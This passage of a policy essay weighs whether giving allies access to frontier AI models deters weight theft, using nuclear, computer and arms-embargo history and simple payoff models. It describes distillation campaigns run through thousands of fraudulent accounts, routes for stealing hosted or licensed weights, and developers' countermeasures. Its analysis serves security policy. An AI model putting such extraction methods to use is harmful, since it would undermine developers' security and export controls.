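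Most reviewers of Miller's later book found his argument about sanctions convincing (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). One objected that the effect of the threat of sanctions is hard to isolate because suppliers of nuclear technology were tightening their controls in the same years. A similar problem would arise with AI if companies improved their security while Washington threatened to cut off allies' access.

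The threat of punishment for stealing a model is currently weaker than the threat for starting a nuclear programme. Congress attached sanctions to nuclear programmes in advance, and allies could see the United States applying them. No comparable law specifies what an ally would lose by stealing a model. A nuclear programme also takes years, which gives Washington time to threaten a government that has misjudged the risk. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) found that such a threat could stop even an active programme if the country was dependent on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Copying a model's weights might take only days, which leaves little time to make one.

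### Who has paid

In the known cases of spying for allies, individuals faced far harsher consequences than governments did. Besides Pollard and Petersen, a court convicted Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, of espionage involving confidential information on American policy towards Iran. The information reportedly reached Israel through a lobbying group, though both the group and Israel deny this.

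| Case | What happened to the individual | What happened publicly to the allied government |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen, for the Netherlands, 1954 | Seven-year sentence | No penalty reported |
| Pollard, for Israel, 1985 | Life sentence; 30 years served | Apology, promised to dismantle a unit, lasting distrust |
| Franklin, allegedly for Israel, 2004 | Conviction | No penalty reported |
| Idaho contractor, travelling to South Korea | Lost job; FBI investigation | Listing as a "sensitive" country, with no official link to the case |

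These are only the cases that became public, and none is a proven theft of technology by an allied government. Still, they suggest that an ally caught once can expect a few weeks of embarrassment and some loss of trust, rather than sanctions or an end to arms sales.

Punishing individuals does discourage theft indirectly. An engineer at an AI company who remembers Pollard may refuse to help a foreign service, which makes the operation harder and more expensive. Officials in the ally's own government can also lose their jobs, as France's defence minister and intelligence chief did after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985. That risk gives an intelligence chief a personal reason to care about exposure, even if he would not otherwise consider the harm to the rest of the country.

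The worked example shows how large the penalty needs to be. Let s be the share of its access that an exposed ally loses, and let L again be everything else it loses. With the other values unchanged, the average gain from theft is:

10 − 27.5s − 0.5L

For the ally that badly wants the weights, the 10 becomes 40.

Even a fairly mild response would deter the first ally. If L is zero, theft is no longer worthwhile once the ally would lose about 36% of the value of its access if caught. If that value were spread evenly over three years, a suspension of just over 13 months would be enough, and Washington might well be willing to impose one.

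If permanent loss of access were the only penalty, the second ally would still gain 12.5 points from theft. To deter it, the United States would have to end its access and impose other losses worth more than 25 points. For Britain, whose agencies rely heavily on American intelligence and by custom do not spy on the United States, a cut in intelligence sharing might easily be a larger loss than that. A partner that had seen the United States forgive Israel within weeks could reasonably expect to lose much less.

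## How access can make theft easier

The fourth premise of deterrence by access is that access does not make theft much easier. In the worked example, theft became worthwhile when access both raised the chance of success from 30% to 60% and cut the chance of exposure from 50% to 20%. An American company could make theft easier for an ally in four ways: letting the ally find out what a model can do, giving it outputs on which to train another model, putting the weights in the ally's data centres, and letting the ally's staff work alongside the company's own.

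Trying a model probably tempts few governments to steal it if they were not already tempted. Developers advertise what their models can do, and Japan was asking for Mythos before it had used it. A cyber agency does learn more from running a model on its own networks than from reading a press release. If a month of use made the agency badly want the weights, its average loss from theft would be 7.5 points instead of 37.5, as in the second version of the worked example. But hosted access is also more valuable when a model exceeds expectations, so the agency would have more to lose by stealing the weights.

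### Distillation through a hosted service

The best evidence on distillation comes from China, an adversary whose companies mostly cannot buy the American models lawfully. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

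In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said that Moonshot, for example, had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

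China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li complained that the American agencies had published no evidence.

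The agencies made at least one mistake. They listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The error doesn't undermine the main accusation, which matches what the developers had separately reported, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress than whether it happened. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a campaign improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.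 Chinese developers also had other help. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

The published numbers measure how much text the companies took, not how much it improved their models. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3, one of the models in question, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Five billion distilled tokens would be about 0.03% of that, so distillation can't have replaced the first and most expensive stage of training. Distillation could still have mattered a great deal later, when developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach a model to reason or write software. To separate its effect from that of good engineering, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs.

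### What the Chinese campaigns imply for allies

An ally with a lawful account could distil a model more conveniently than Moonshot did, but the Chinese campaigns suggest that a determined distiller can get large quantities of output from any publicly sold model without lawful access. So giving an ally a normal subscription adds very little to the risk. Early access adds more, because an organisation vetted for Mythos 5 can collect outputs that a fraudulent account probably cannot.

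The Chinese companies also had little to lose, because Anthropic's terms already excluded them and they could replace a closed account the same day. An allied government caught distilling a model could lose access for its whole country, so the companies' campaigns are weak evidence of how an ally would behave.

An ally might also have less need to distil, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. A government willing to use a Chinese model can download one that may already contain some of what Moonshot took from Fable 5.

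The temptation is strongest for an ally that is building its own model. It may lawfully use an American service for its ministries' work but may not train a competing model on the outputs. This rule clearly forbids a laboratory from collecting a million answers and training on them, but it is less clear whether the laboratory's engineers may use an American coding assistant to write their training software. The NSA, CISA and FBI's account of MiniMax's misconduct included its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. A British or French developer might do the same and consider it ordinary use.

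The law may also protect outputs less well than weights. Just Security notes that it is unsettled whether outputs extracted this way count as trade secrets, which would matter under both the Economic Espionage Act and the 2022 sanctions law. Unauthorised-access charges might fit the Chinese campaigns better, because those companies used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. But an ally that collected outputs through its own account would have had permission to log in, so the provider's main remedy would be to end the contract.

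Measures against distillation could make hosted access worse for honest allies. The agencies advise developers to watch for very heavy use and for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. An allied cyber agency newly given access and checking its country's software for flaws would look much the same. The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If a developer did this to the allied agency by mistake, the ally might miss flaws without knowing why.

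The provider could avoid such mistakes by agreeing on the agency's expected use in advance and checking its queries. But the agency may want a dedicated instance in its own building to keep those queries private. If the provider can't see the queries or the answers, it will struggle to notice that the agency is training another model on them.

### Weights in an ally's data centre

Hosted access does not put the weights anywhere new. A dedicated instance or a licence does, and every extra site is another place where someone could steal them. If each of n sites has the same independent chance r of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss is:

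1 − (1 − r)^n

If each site has a 2% chance of theft, the total risk is 2% for one site and about 18% for ten. Real sites differ, so one badly run data centre could add more risk than nine well-run ones. A disconnected system in a guarded military building would still add to the total risk, even though it might be harder to break into than the developer's own network because attackers couldn't reach it over the internet.

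When a server is in an allied government's building, that government has the easiest access to it. Google designed its connected version to keep the owner from reading the weights, but an agency that hosts the server could spend years looking for a weakness in that design.

Suppose this raised the agency's chance of success from 30% to 60%, and the other values in the first version of the worked example stayed the same. If d is the chance of exposure, the average gain from attempting theft is:

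25 − 80d

Theft is then worthwhile for the ally only if the chance of exposure is below about 31%. The supplier could keep the chance higher than that by recording every attempt to open the machine, inspecting the hardware at short notice and making each copy of the weights traceable. The ally could refuse inspections, but the United States could make them a condition of the sale.

The same precautions would not deter the ally that badly wants the weights. Its average gain would be 85 − 80d, which is positive even if exposure is certain, because the ally would keep any copy it had made. To deter it, Washington would need larger penalties, a much harder design to break, or a weaker model on the ally's premises. Google already offers mostly weaker models for customers to run on their own premises.

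An ally with a licensed, disconnected copy of a model has less reason to steal it, because it can already run the model in secret. A stolen copy would mainly let the ally ignore the licence, keep the model after the licence ended, or pass it to others. The ally could do some of this without espionage by breaking its promises about the copy it already has.

### Thieves who came through an ally

An ally can honour its agreement and still give someone else a way to steal. The most damaging example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who fled to Britain in the 1930s. In 1941 he joined the British atomic bomb project and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. He went to the United States with a British scientific mission in late 1943 and reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, in August 1944. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that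 its security service had cleared him.

Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs went undetected until American codebreakers read old Soviet messages that pointed to him. Congress had already shut Britain out of American nuclear work by the time he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

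Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited a partnership among Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The three countries had set up a consortium, Urenco, to enrich uranium for power stations with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. In 1972 Khan took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. His work took him to the enrichment plant at Almelo, where he helped translate German design documents. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts.

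Pakistan built its enrichment programme around these designs. Khan later spread the technology to other countries. According to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he helped Pakistan transfer sensitive nuclear technology and materials to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Theft on this scale was unusual. Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), lists 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuges and classifies only Pakistan as having acquired the technology covertly.

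The thefts harmed the British and Dutch governments, which would have stopped them if they had known in time. Deterrence by access works on an ally's incentives, so it would not have prevented either theft. Better vetting and tighter limits on what each man could see might have helped.

Fuchs could write down secrets, but he could also explain how the parts of the bomb worked together. Khan took documents and a knowledge of suppliers, which helped Pakistan buy what it couldn't make. Engineers from an allied ministry who helped an American developer install a model could likewise learn how to run it efficiently and whom to ask when it failed. Someone who later stole the weights could make better use of them with such an engineer's help.

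Access can therefore lower the risk that an ally steals a model while raising the risk that an adversary steals it through that ally. This may leave the United States worse off, because it would usually worry more about China having a stolen copy than about France having one. The risk of theft by an adversary also makes access less dependable for the ally, which could lose it because a foreign spy got a job in its data centre, even if the ally never tried to steal a model itself.

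### The dispute over civilian nuclear aid

A country that learns to run a nuclear reactor also learns part of what it needs to build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raises the risk.

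His dissertation contains an earlier version of the analysis. For each country and year, Fuhrmann counted the agreements that had entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated how this number affected the time before a country started a weapons programme, allowing for its wealth, industry, conflicts and political system. Each additional agreement raised the risk of starting a programme in a given year by 11–12%, depending on which list of programmes he used, and the risk of acquiring a weapon by 8–12%. Because these increases compound, Argentina's rise from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978 would more than double its risk of starting a programme on the lower estimate. A lasting rivalry with another country had a much larger effect, raising that risk by about 750–870%.

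Counting agreements is a crude measure of help. Luxembourg had signed 63, more than India's 39. The estimates also depend heavily on adjustments for other factors, since without them each agreement raised the risk by less than 2%. And a government that already wanted a bomb might seek civilian help as a first step, but Fuhrmann still found the link when he modelled the demand for agreements and the pursuit of weapons together.

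Kroenig examined a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It includes help designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that can make such material, but not power reactors or scientific exchanges. Using data on all countries from 1945 to 2000, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%. The estimated effect was larger still when he compared recipients only with otherwise similar countries.

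These figures rest on very few cases. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig repeated the analysis without each of the three in turn and got similar results. But he credits Pakistan's help to France and China, and his measure does not include what Khan took from the Netherlands, so it may attribute some of the effect of theft to aid. Nine of the 12 recipients had not built a weapon by 2000. One of the nine was Japan, an American ally that France had helped with a plant for separating plutonium.

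The two studies agree that sensitive assistance helps countries acquire weapons, but they differ over ordinary civilian aid, which Fuhrmann thinks is dangerous too. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a published response to his article. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is the most thorough later challenge to the wider idea that civilian nuclear programs lead to weapons.

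Miller looked at whether a country had built power reactors, rather than at agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working reactor had a 0.17% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with a reactor had the higher chance, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%. That difference rests on about four weapons programmes. He found no statistically significant link in nine further analyses, most of which adjusted for other differences between countries. He acknowledges that a real effect is hard to detect when events are this rare, so his study rules out a very large effect more convincingly than a modest one.

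Miller argues that reactors make a secret weapons programme technically easier but politically harder. A country with reactors buys equipment from foreign companies and usually accepts inspections, which gives intelligence agencies more to watch. It also depends on imported fuel, so sanctions would hurt it more. He notes that Israel, North Korea and Syria pursued weapons without a public energy programme that would have attracted attention.

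The second part of this explanation is close to forfeiture in the AI case, because an ally that runs its hospitals and ministries on an American model would suffer if it lost that model. The first part suggests that access might raise the chance of exposure, since the supplier would know the ally's engineers and have a reason to visit its data centres, though this effect is probably weaker for AI. A server running stolen weights looks like any other server, so it is harder to spot than a secret reactor, which is a large building with one main purpose. There is also no international inspectorate that checks what allied governments run on their chips.

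### Selling electricity or selling a reactor

A ministry that uses a hosted AI model never receives a copy of it, so if it loses access, it keeps only the reports and software it has produced. However, a developer can use a model's outputs to train another model.

A connected instance runs on the ally's own soil, but the supplier monitors it, and it soon stops working if the supplier withdraws approval. The ally's engineers might still find a way to extract the model.

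Licensing model weights to run on disconnected systems most closely resembles what Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Fuhrmann's dissertation describes producing the nuclear material as by far the hardest part of making a bomb. Training is the hardest part of making a frontier model, and anyone with a readable copy of the weights can skip it. Weights are also easier to spread than uranium, because an ally that gives away a copy still has its own.

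Joint development resembles the scientific training that worried Fuhrmann. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working, according to Kroenig, so Pakistan received their experience along with the technology. An allied engineer who had helped train an American model would take home skills the supplier could not revoke. But those skills might make her government more interested in building its own model than in stealing one.

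For weight theft, Kroenig's distinction fits AI better than Fuhrmann's broader warning. Using a hosted model brings an ally hardly any closer to the weights, so the United States could offer hosted access widely without much added risk. But the intelligence agency with the most reason to steal cannot send its secrets to a hosted service. To satisfy that agency, the United States would have to install a very good model in the agency's own building, where the weights would be easier to steal.

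## What allies did when technology was withheld

If lawful access discourages allies from stealing technology, withholding it should push some of them towards theft. The June 2026 order lasted only 18 days, too short to test this with AI models. But suppliers have withheld nuclear secrets, computers, fighter aircraft and warships from friendly governments for years at a time. Britain and France mostly responded by building their own. Israel, which had just fought one war and feared another, bought stolen engine drawings and sailed its warships out of a French port.

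### Britain and the McMahon Act

British scientists helped build the first American atomic bombs, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in a private note that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. The Americans later lost track of their copy. UK Defence Journal recounts that Britain sent Washington a photocopy, but American nuclear officials questioned whether it was genuine. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with all other countries from 1 January 1947. Anyone who passed them restricted atomic information could face the death penalty.

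Britain had no other supplier, so it could either build a bomb or go without. History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test* describes a secret cabinet committee meeting in October 1946 at which two ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, opposed a British bomb because of the cost. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Ministers decided to go ahead on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect and more than two years before NATO was founded. History of Government's *What's the context* (2022) says the programme made no economic sense and attributes the decision to Britain's vulnerability and its wish for independence.

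Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. It had less need to steal the technology than most countries would have had, because its scientists had learned much of it while working at Los Alamos, and that earlier access had made it possible for Britain to build its own bomb.

According to a UK Government factsheet, Britain first successfully tested H-bombs in 1957 and 1958. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored nuclear sharing. The historian Baylis calls it "one of the most remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states". Britain's H-bomb probably helped bring about the change, since withholding secrets could no longer prevent Britain from having one. But President Eisenhower already thought the Act had been a mistake, and the Soviet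 launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made the US government more eager to pool its efforts with allies.

The McMahon Act also cut off Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project. Canada never built a bomb, and there is no well-known case of it trying to steal one. It had much less reason to fear that the United States would leave it undefended.

### French bombs and American computers

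France wanted nuclear weapons so it could rely less on American ones. Eisenhower was willing to share the technology, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. France tested its own bomb in February 1960. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) put the American refusal in writing, stating that the United States opposed new nuclear forces outside NATO's control.

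*Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* says that officials should deny France anything that would significantly help it acquire an independent nuclear force, but take equal care not to deny it anything else. Rusk wanted to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, which the United States had agreed to supply in 1959. He wrote that a refusal would hardly inconvenience French engineers, but the French government would see it as a broken commitment. He thought blocking two computer sales would not raise the same problem, because no agreement between the governments covered them, but he had not yet decided whether to block them.

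In May 1965 the United States refused to license the export of large computers to France's Atomic Energy Commission, according to a timeline in *Les supercalculateurs* by the historian Mounier-Kuhn (2013). The commission had wanted a new machine from Control Data or IBM, and American officials feared that it would use the machine to design an H-bomb.

But the weapons designers already had American computers. Pierre Billaud directed their laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, until 1966. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) describes the many simulations his team ran on an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful machines of the early 1960s. In October 1966 the two governments agreed that the commission's civil side could buy larger computers. The civil side got a Control Data 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968, while the ban on sales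 to the weapons division continued.

Weapons designers might have borrowed time on the civil machines, since the civil and military sides belonged to the same organisation. Neither Mounier-Kuhn nor Billaud and Journé mention them doing so. In any case, the larger machines came too late for the main discovery. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, worked out how X-rays from a small atomic explosion could compress the H-bomb's fuel.

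France tested an H-bomb in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Billaud blames most of the delay on a defence ministry that would not pay for the research. China, which could not buy American computers at all, took less than three years. So the American computer ban probably did little to slow the French.

Later, in the mid-1970s, France ordered a Control Data 7600 for weapons design through the company's French affiliate before anyone had licensed the export. This looks more like an attempt to get round the ban, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explain in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Henry Kissinger had promised to consider the request sympathetically and that the Pentagon had suggested there would be no problem. Control Data then applied for a licence in the normal way. Officials had repeatedly told IBM that such sales were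 forbidden, and it complained when it found out.

*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended approving the sale. Kissinger thought a refusal might slow the French programme but would not stop it, and that French designers might try to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned. None of these accounts describes smuggling or a front company. France mostly got its computing power by buying what it was allowed to and bargaining for the rest.

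France did get nuclear information indirectly. Billaud recalls that French scientists knew roughly the size, weight and power of the American weapons at NATO bases, partly from "tips we had managed to get". In September 1967 a senior British weapons scientist, Sir William Cook, passed the French embassy in London a short technical message that confirmed Carayol's design. Billaud and Journé think Cook almost certainly had official approval, because Britain wanted France to stop blocking its entry to the Common Market. They estimate the message saved one or two months. Billaud had contributed to the design, so he had some reason to play down outside help, but the design existed five months before the message arrived.

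### A national computer plan

In 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. Beltran and Griset, in *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique*, give the American refusals as one reason. Another was that the French manufacturer Bull could not compete with American companies, and General Electric had bought a majority of it in 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, describes it as part of de Gaulle's wider pursuit of national independence.

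The plan did not replace what Washington had withheld. Mounier-Kuhn notes that the new national company, CII, aimed for mid-range business computers and had only vague plans for a very large one. France kept buying foreign machines, and by 1969 it had 148 large computers, more than any country except the United States. The government had spent over $100 million on the plan by 1971, but CII merged into the partly American-owned Honeywell-Bull in 1976. Some of today's sovereign AI programmes could turn out the same way, with a national company selling modest models to ministries while the intelligence agencies still want American ones.

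### Covert help for France

President Nixon reversed the policy on French nuclear weapons after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the secret American help in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, drawing on interviews with more than 100 former officials. He described "negative guidance", in which American scientists told the French whether they were on the right track without giving them designs. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* compares this to a game of twenty questions.

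The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the first Bush administration confirmed the United States had shared some nuclear weapons information with France since 1972, but disputed Ullman's claim that this broke the law. Documents released since then support most of his account. They show American help with missiles and safety, and a 1973 French request for negative guidance on a warhead's trigger. They do not show whether or when officials approved that request, and in 1975 Sonnenfeldt, by then a senior State Department official, told the French that the law was an obstacle.

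The French said that American help had saved them "time and money", but it came only after they had built a nuclear force without it. According to the Wilson Center, Kissinger then rationed the help, planning to "whet their appetites" with small pieces of information so that the White House would keep its leverage. France's own programme had given Washington a reason to offer access, and Kissinger tried to make France reluctant to lose it.

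### The Mirage drawings

France had been Israel's main arms supplier since the mid-1950s, but imposed an embargo just before the Six-Day War of June 1967. It refused to deliver 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had already bought. The Israeli air force also needed engines and parts for the older Mirages it depended on. Israel could turn to the United States for other aircraft, but its first American Phantom fighters did not arrive until September 1969. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was rebuilding Egypt's armed forces.

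The Swiss air force flew Mirages too, and the Swiss company Sulzer made their engines under a French licence. Alfred Frauenknecht, a senior engineer at Sulzer, reportedly first contacted Israeli agents in the spring of 1968, less than a year after the embargo began, according to JTA's *Israelis Have No Comment on Report*. Frauenknecht burned waste paper in place of the original blueprints and hid the blueprints in crates, along with models and some engine parts. Barges carried the crates across the Rhine at night to West Germany, where Israeli agents collected them.

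The crates held some 200,000 documents weighing more than two tons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans*. The documents included drawings of the machines needed to make the engine's parts, which would have been very useful to a country that had never produced the engine. Israel paid 860,000 Swiss francs, then about $200,000, according to JTA's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor*, but NZPA-Reuter gives a figure about a tenth as large. Either amount would have been far less than the cost of developing a jet engine.

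Swiss police arrested Frauenknecht on 23 September 1969. At his trial in 1971, he admitted selling the plans but denied breaking the law. JTA's *Swiss Engineer on Trial for Selling Secret Plans of Mirage Engine* reports that his lawyer asked for an acquittal, arguing that Frauenknecht had helped a "friend in trouble" that could not get the aircraft it had bought. The judges accepted that greed was not his motive, though they thought he had been interested in getting rich. They convicted him of economic espionage and treason and sentenced him to four and a half years of hard labour.

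Israel faced only mild consequences, as it later did over Pollard. Switzerland expelled an Israeli official, Colonel Zvi Alon, according to JTA's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans*. Israeli officials said they had never heard of Frauenknecht. Some of the harm fell on Switzerland, which had not imposed the embargo. The prosecutor said the sale had seriously damaged Swiss interests abroad, according to JTA's *Swiss Prosecutor Demands 7 Year Prison Term for Frauenkhecht*. A company that makes foreign weapons under licence needs the owner to trust it with the drawings.

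Israel later built its own version of the Mirage, the Nesher, but it is unclear how much the Swiss drawings contributed. Israel's ANU Museum credits Frauenknecht with supplying the full plans for the Mirage 5, but most reports of his trial concern the engine. MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* gives two rival accounts. The official Israeli account is that Israel had a complete set of Mirage drawings before the embargo. The other is that the French manufacturer Dassault quietly supplied tools and parts for the airframe despite the embargo. The Nesher's successor, the Kfir, used an American engine instead of the Mirage's.

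### The boats at Cherbourg

Israel had also ordered 12 patrol boats from a shipyard in Cherbourg and planned to arm them with its new Gabriel missile. Israel needed the boats much more urgently after October 1967, when an Egyptian boat sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with a Soviet Styx missile. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, the Styx had more than twice the Gabriel's range, and the Soviet Union had given Egypt and Syria dozens of boats that carried it.

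In December 1968 Israeli commandos destroyed aircraft at Beirut's airport in retaliation for a Palestinian attack. According to HistoryNet, France then tightened its embargo, which trapped the last five boats in Cherbourg. The shipyard still finished them, and France let Israeli crews take them out on practice runs with limited fuel.

Admiral Mordechai Limon, who ran Israel's arms-buying office in Paris, wanted to sail the missile boats out of Cherbourg. Jewish Journal reports that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that France might break off relations. Deterrence relies on that kind of fear, but Israel then found a way to make the departure look lawful. Its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, set up a front shipping company to buy the boats, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Israel Smuggles Sa’ar Class Missile Boats Out of Cherbourg*.

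The crews did little to hide their preparations. *Israel's Fugitive Flotilla*, in Time, describes young Israelis searching the town on Christmas Eve 1969 for cold tablets, vitamins and American cigarettes, and cheerfully telling people they were going home for Christmas. The boats left before dawn without lights and kept radio silence as far as Gibraltar. Tankers refuelled them off Sicily, and they reached Haifa on New Year's Eve after sailing about 3,000 miles.

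France was furious but did not break off relations. It had already stopped selling Israel weapons, so it had few penalties left to impose, and Israel turned to the United States.

### What made theft attractive

The table compares the five refusals.

| What the supplier withheld | Lawful alternatives | What the ally did | Cost to the ally | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrets, from Britain | Build, or rely on American protection | Built a bomb in under six years | An expensive programme | Less say over a new nuclear force |
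| Nuclear help, from France | Build, or rely on American protection | Built a bomb; later got secret help | An expensive programme; a late H-bomb | A nuclear ally outside its control |
| Large computers, from France | Smaller American computers | Bargained for some; funded a national industry | Over $100 million by 1971 | Lost sales; a subsidised competitor |
| Mirage fighters, from Israel | American aircraft, after a delay | Bought stolen drawings; built its own version | An expelled official | Lost its position as main supplier |
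| Five boats, from Israel | Few that were quick | Sailed them out under cover of a sale | A diplomatic row | Embarrassment |

The embargo made theft more attractive to Israel by removing some of the usual penalties. In the worked example, an ally without access gained a net 5 from attempting theft, with other losses worth 40 at risk. If the supplier has already cut off most of what it could threaten to withdraw, leaving only 10 at risk, the net gain rises to 20. Washington has never cut off an ally as thoroughly as France cut off Israel. If it withdrew intelligence sharing and arms as well as AI models in the same dispute, it would have very little left to deter theft.

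Israel also felt entitled to what it took, and so did people who helped it. Frauenknecht's defence depended on the 50 Mirages that Israel had bought but not received. But buying aircraft gave Israel no right to Sulzer's production drawings. An ally that paid for three years of hosted access and lost it after one might feel a similar grievance, although its contract never included the weights.

The boats were different because Israel took only what it had ordered. The closest AI equivalent would be a government that has licensed model weights in its own data centre and refuses to delete them when Washington tells it to. It would need a legal argument that the licence was still valid, rather than espionage or smuggling.

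The drawings came from a licensed producer in a third country, which suggests that a model installed in one country could be stolen there by another. If the United States refused a model to Saudi Arabia but installed it in Norway, Saudi agents could look for a Norwegian insider like Frauenknecht, and the Norwegian government might respond as mildly as Switzerland did. The American developer would depend on Norwegian police to catch the thief and Norwegian diplomats to punish Saudi Arabia.

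### How far three cases can carry the argument

The cases show that denial does not always lead to theft, but they are too few and too unusual to show how often it does. Historians remember the Cherbourg boats because the escape was spectacular, and they rarely write books about allies that quietly accepted a refusal. Less famous cases, such as Canada's, give a different impression.

Secrecy biases the record the other way, because it can make theft look rarer than it was. Israel's purchase of the drawings became public because Swiss police caught the seller. If British or French agents stole American nuclear secrets in those years and were never caught, this section would describe their governments as having chosen to build rather than steal.

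It hardly takes other cases to show that the embargo led Israel to take the boats covertly, since without it Israel would have sailed them home openly. The evidence that the embargo led Israel to obtain the drawings is weaker. The first known contact came months after the embargo began, and Frauenknecht gave the embargo as a reason for helping. But Israel expected another war and might have wanted to make its own engines anyway, since any foreign supplier could prove unreliable.

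The cases differ in too many ways for the embargo to explain why Israel turned to theft and the others mostly did not. Israel faced armed neighbours, while Britain and France had American troops in Europe for most of the period. Israel also needed a few specific products, such as drawings that an engineer could put in crates and boats that a crew could sail away, whereas a nuclear programme needs reactors, uranium and thousands of trained people. Model weights are more like the drawings, because a thief could carry them away.

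### Whether an ally would have time to build

An ally that lost access to a frontier model could not keep pace by building a replacement, the way Britain replaced American bombs. If a national programme took 18 months to match the best model available at the cut-off, the newest American models could by then manage tasks 32 times as long, because the length of task that leading models can handle would have doubled five times at the pace METR measured.

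Few allies could afford to catch up. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions, if trends continued. He also found that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Washington could therefore also withhold chips to obstruct an ally's attempt to build a model, much as it withheld computers from France.

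A programme that falls behind can still be useful. The United States tested its first H-bomb on 1 November 1952, less than a month after Britain's first atomic test. The British bomb was outclassed, but it could still destroy a city. An outdated AI model would likewise be useful for work that does not require competing with newer ones.

For most purposes, though, an allied ministry that lost access to a hosted model would have a quicker option than building or stealing one. At the delays Raschka measured, it could expect an open-weight model of similar quality within about three to six months. Britain had no equivalent option for the bomb. Stealing the original model would also take time. More than a year passed between the first known Israeli contact with Frauenknecht and his arrest.

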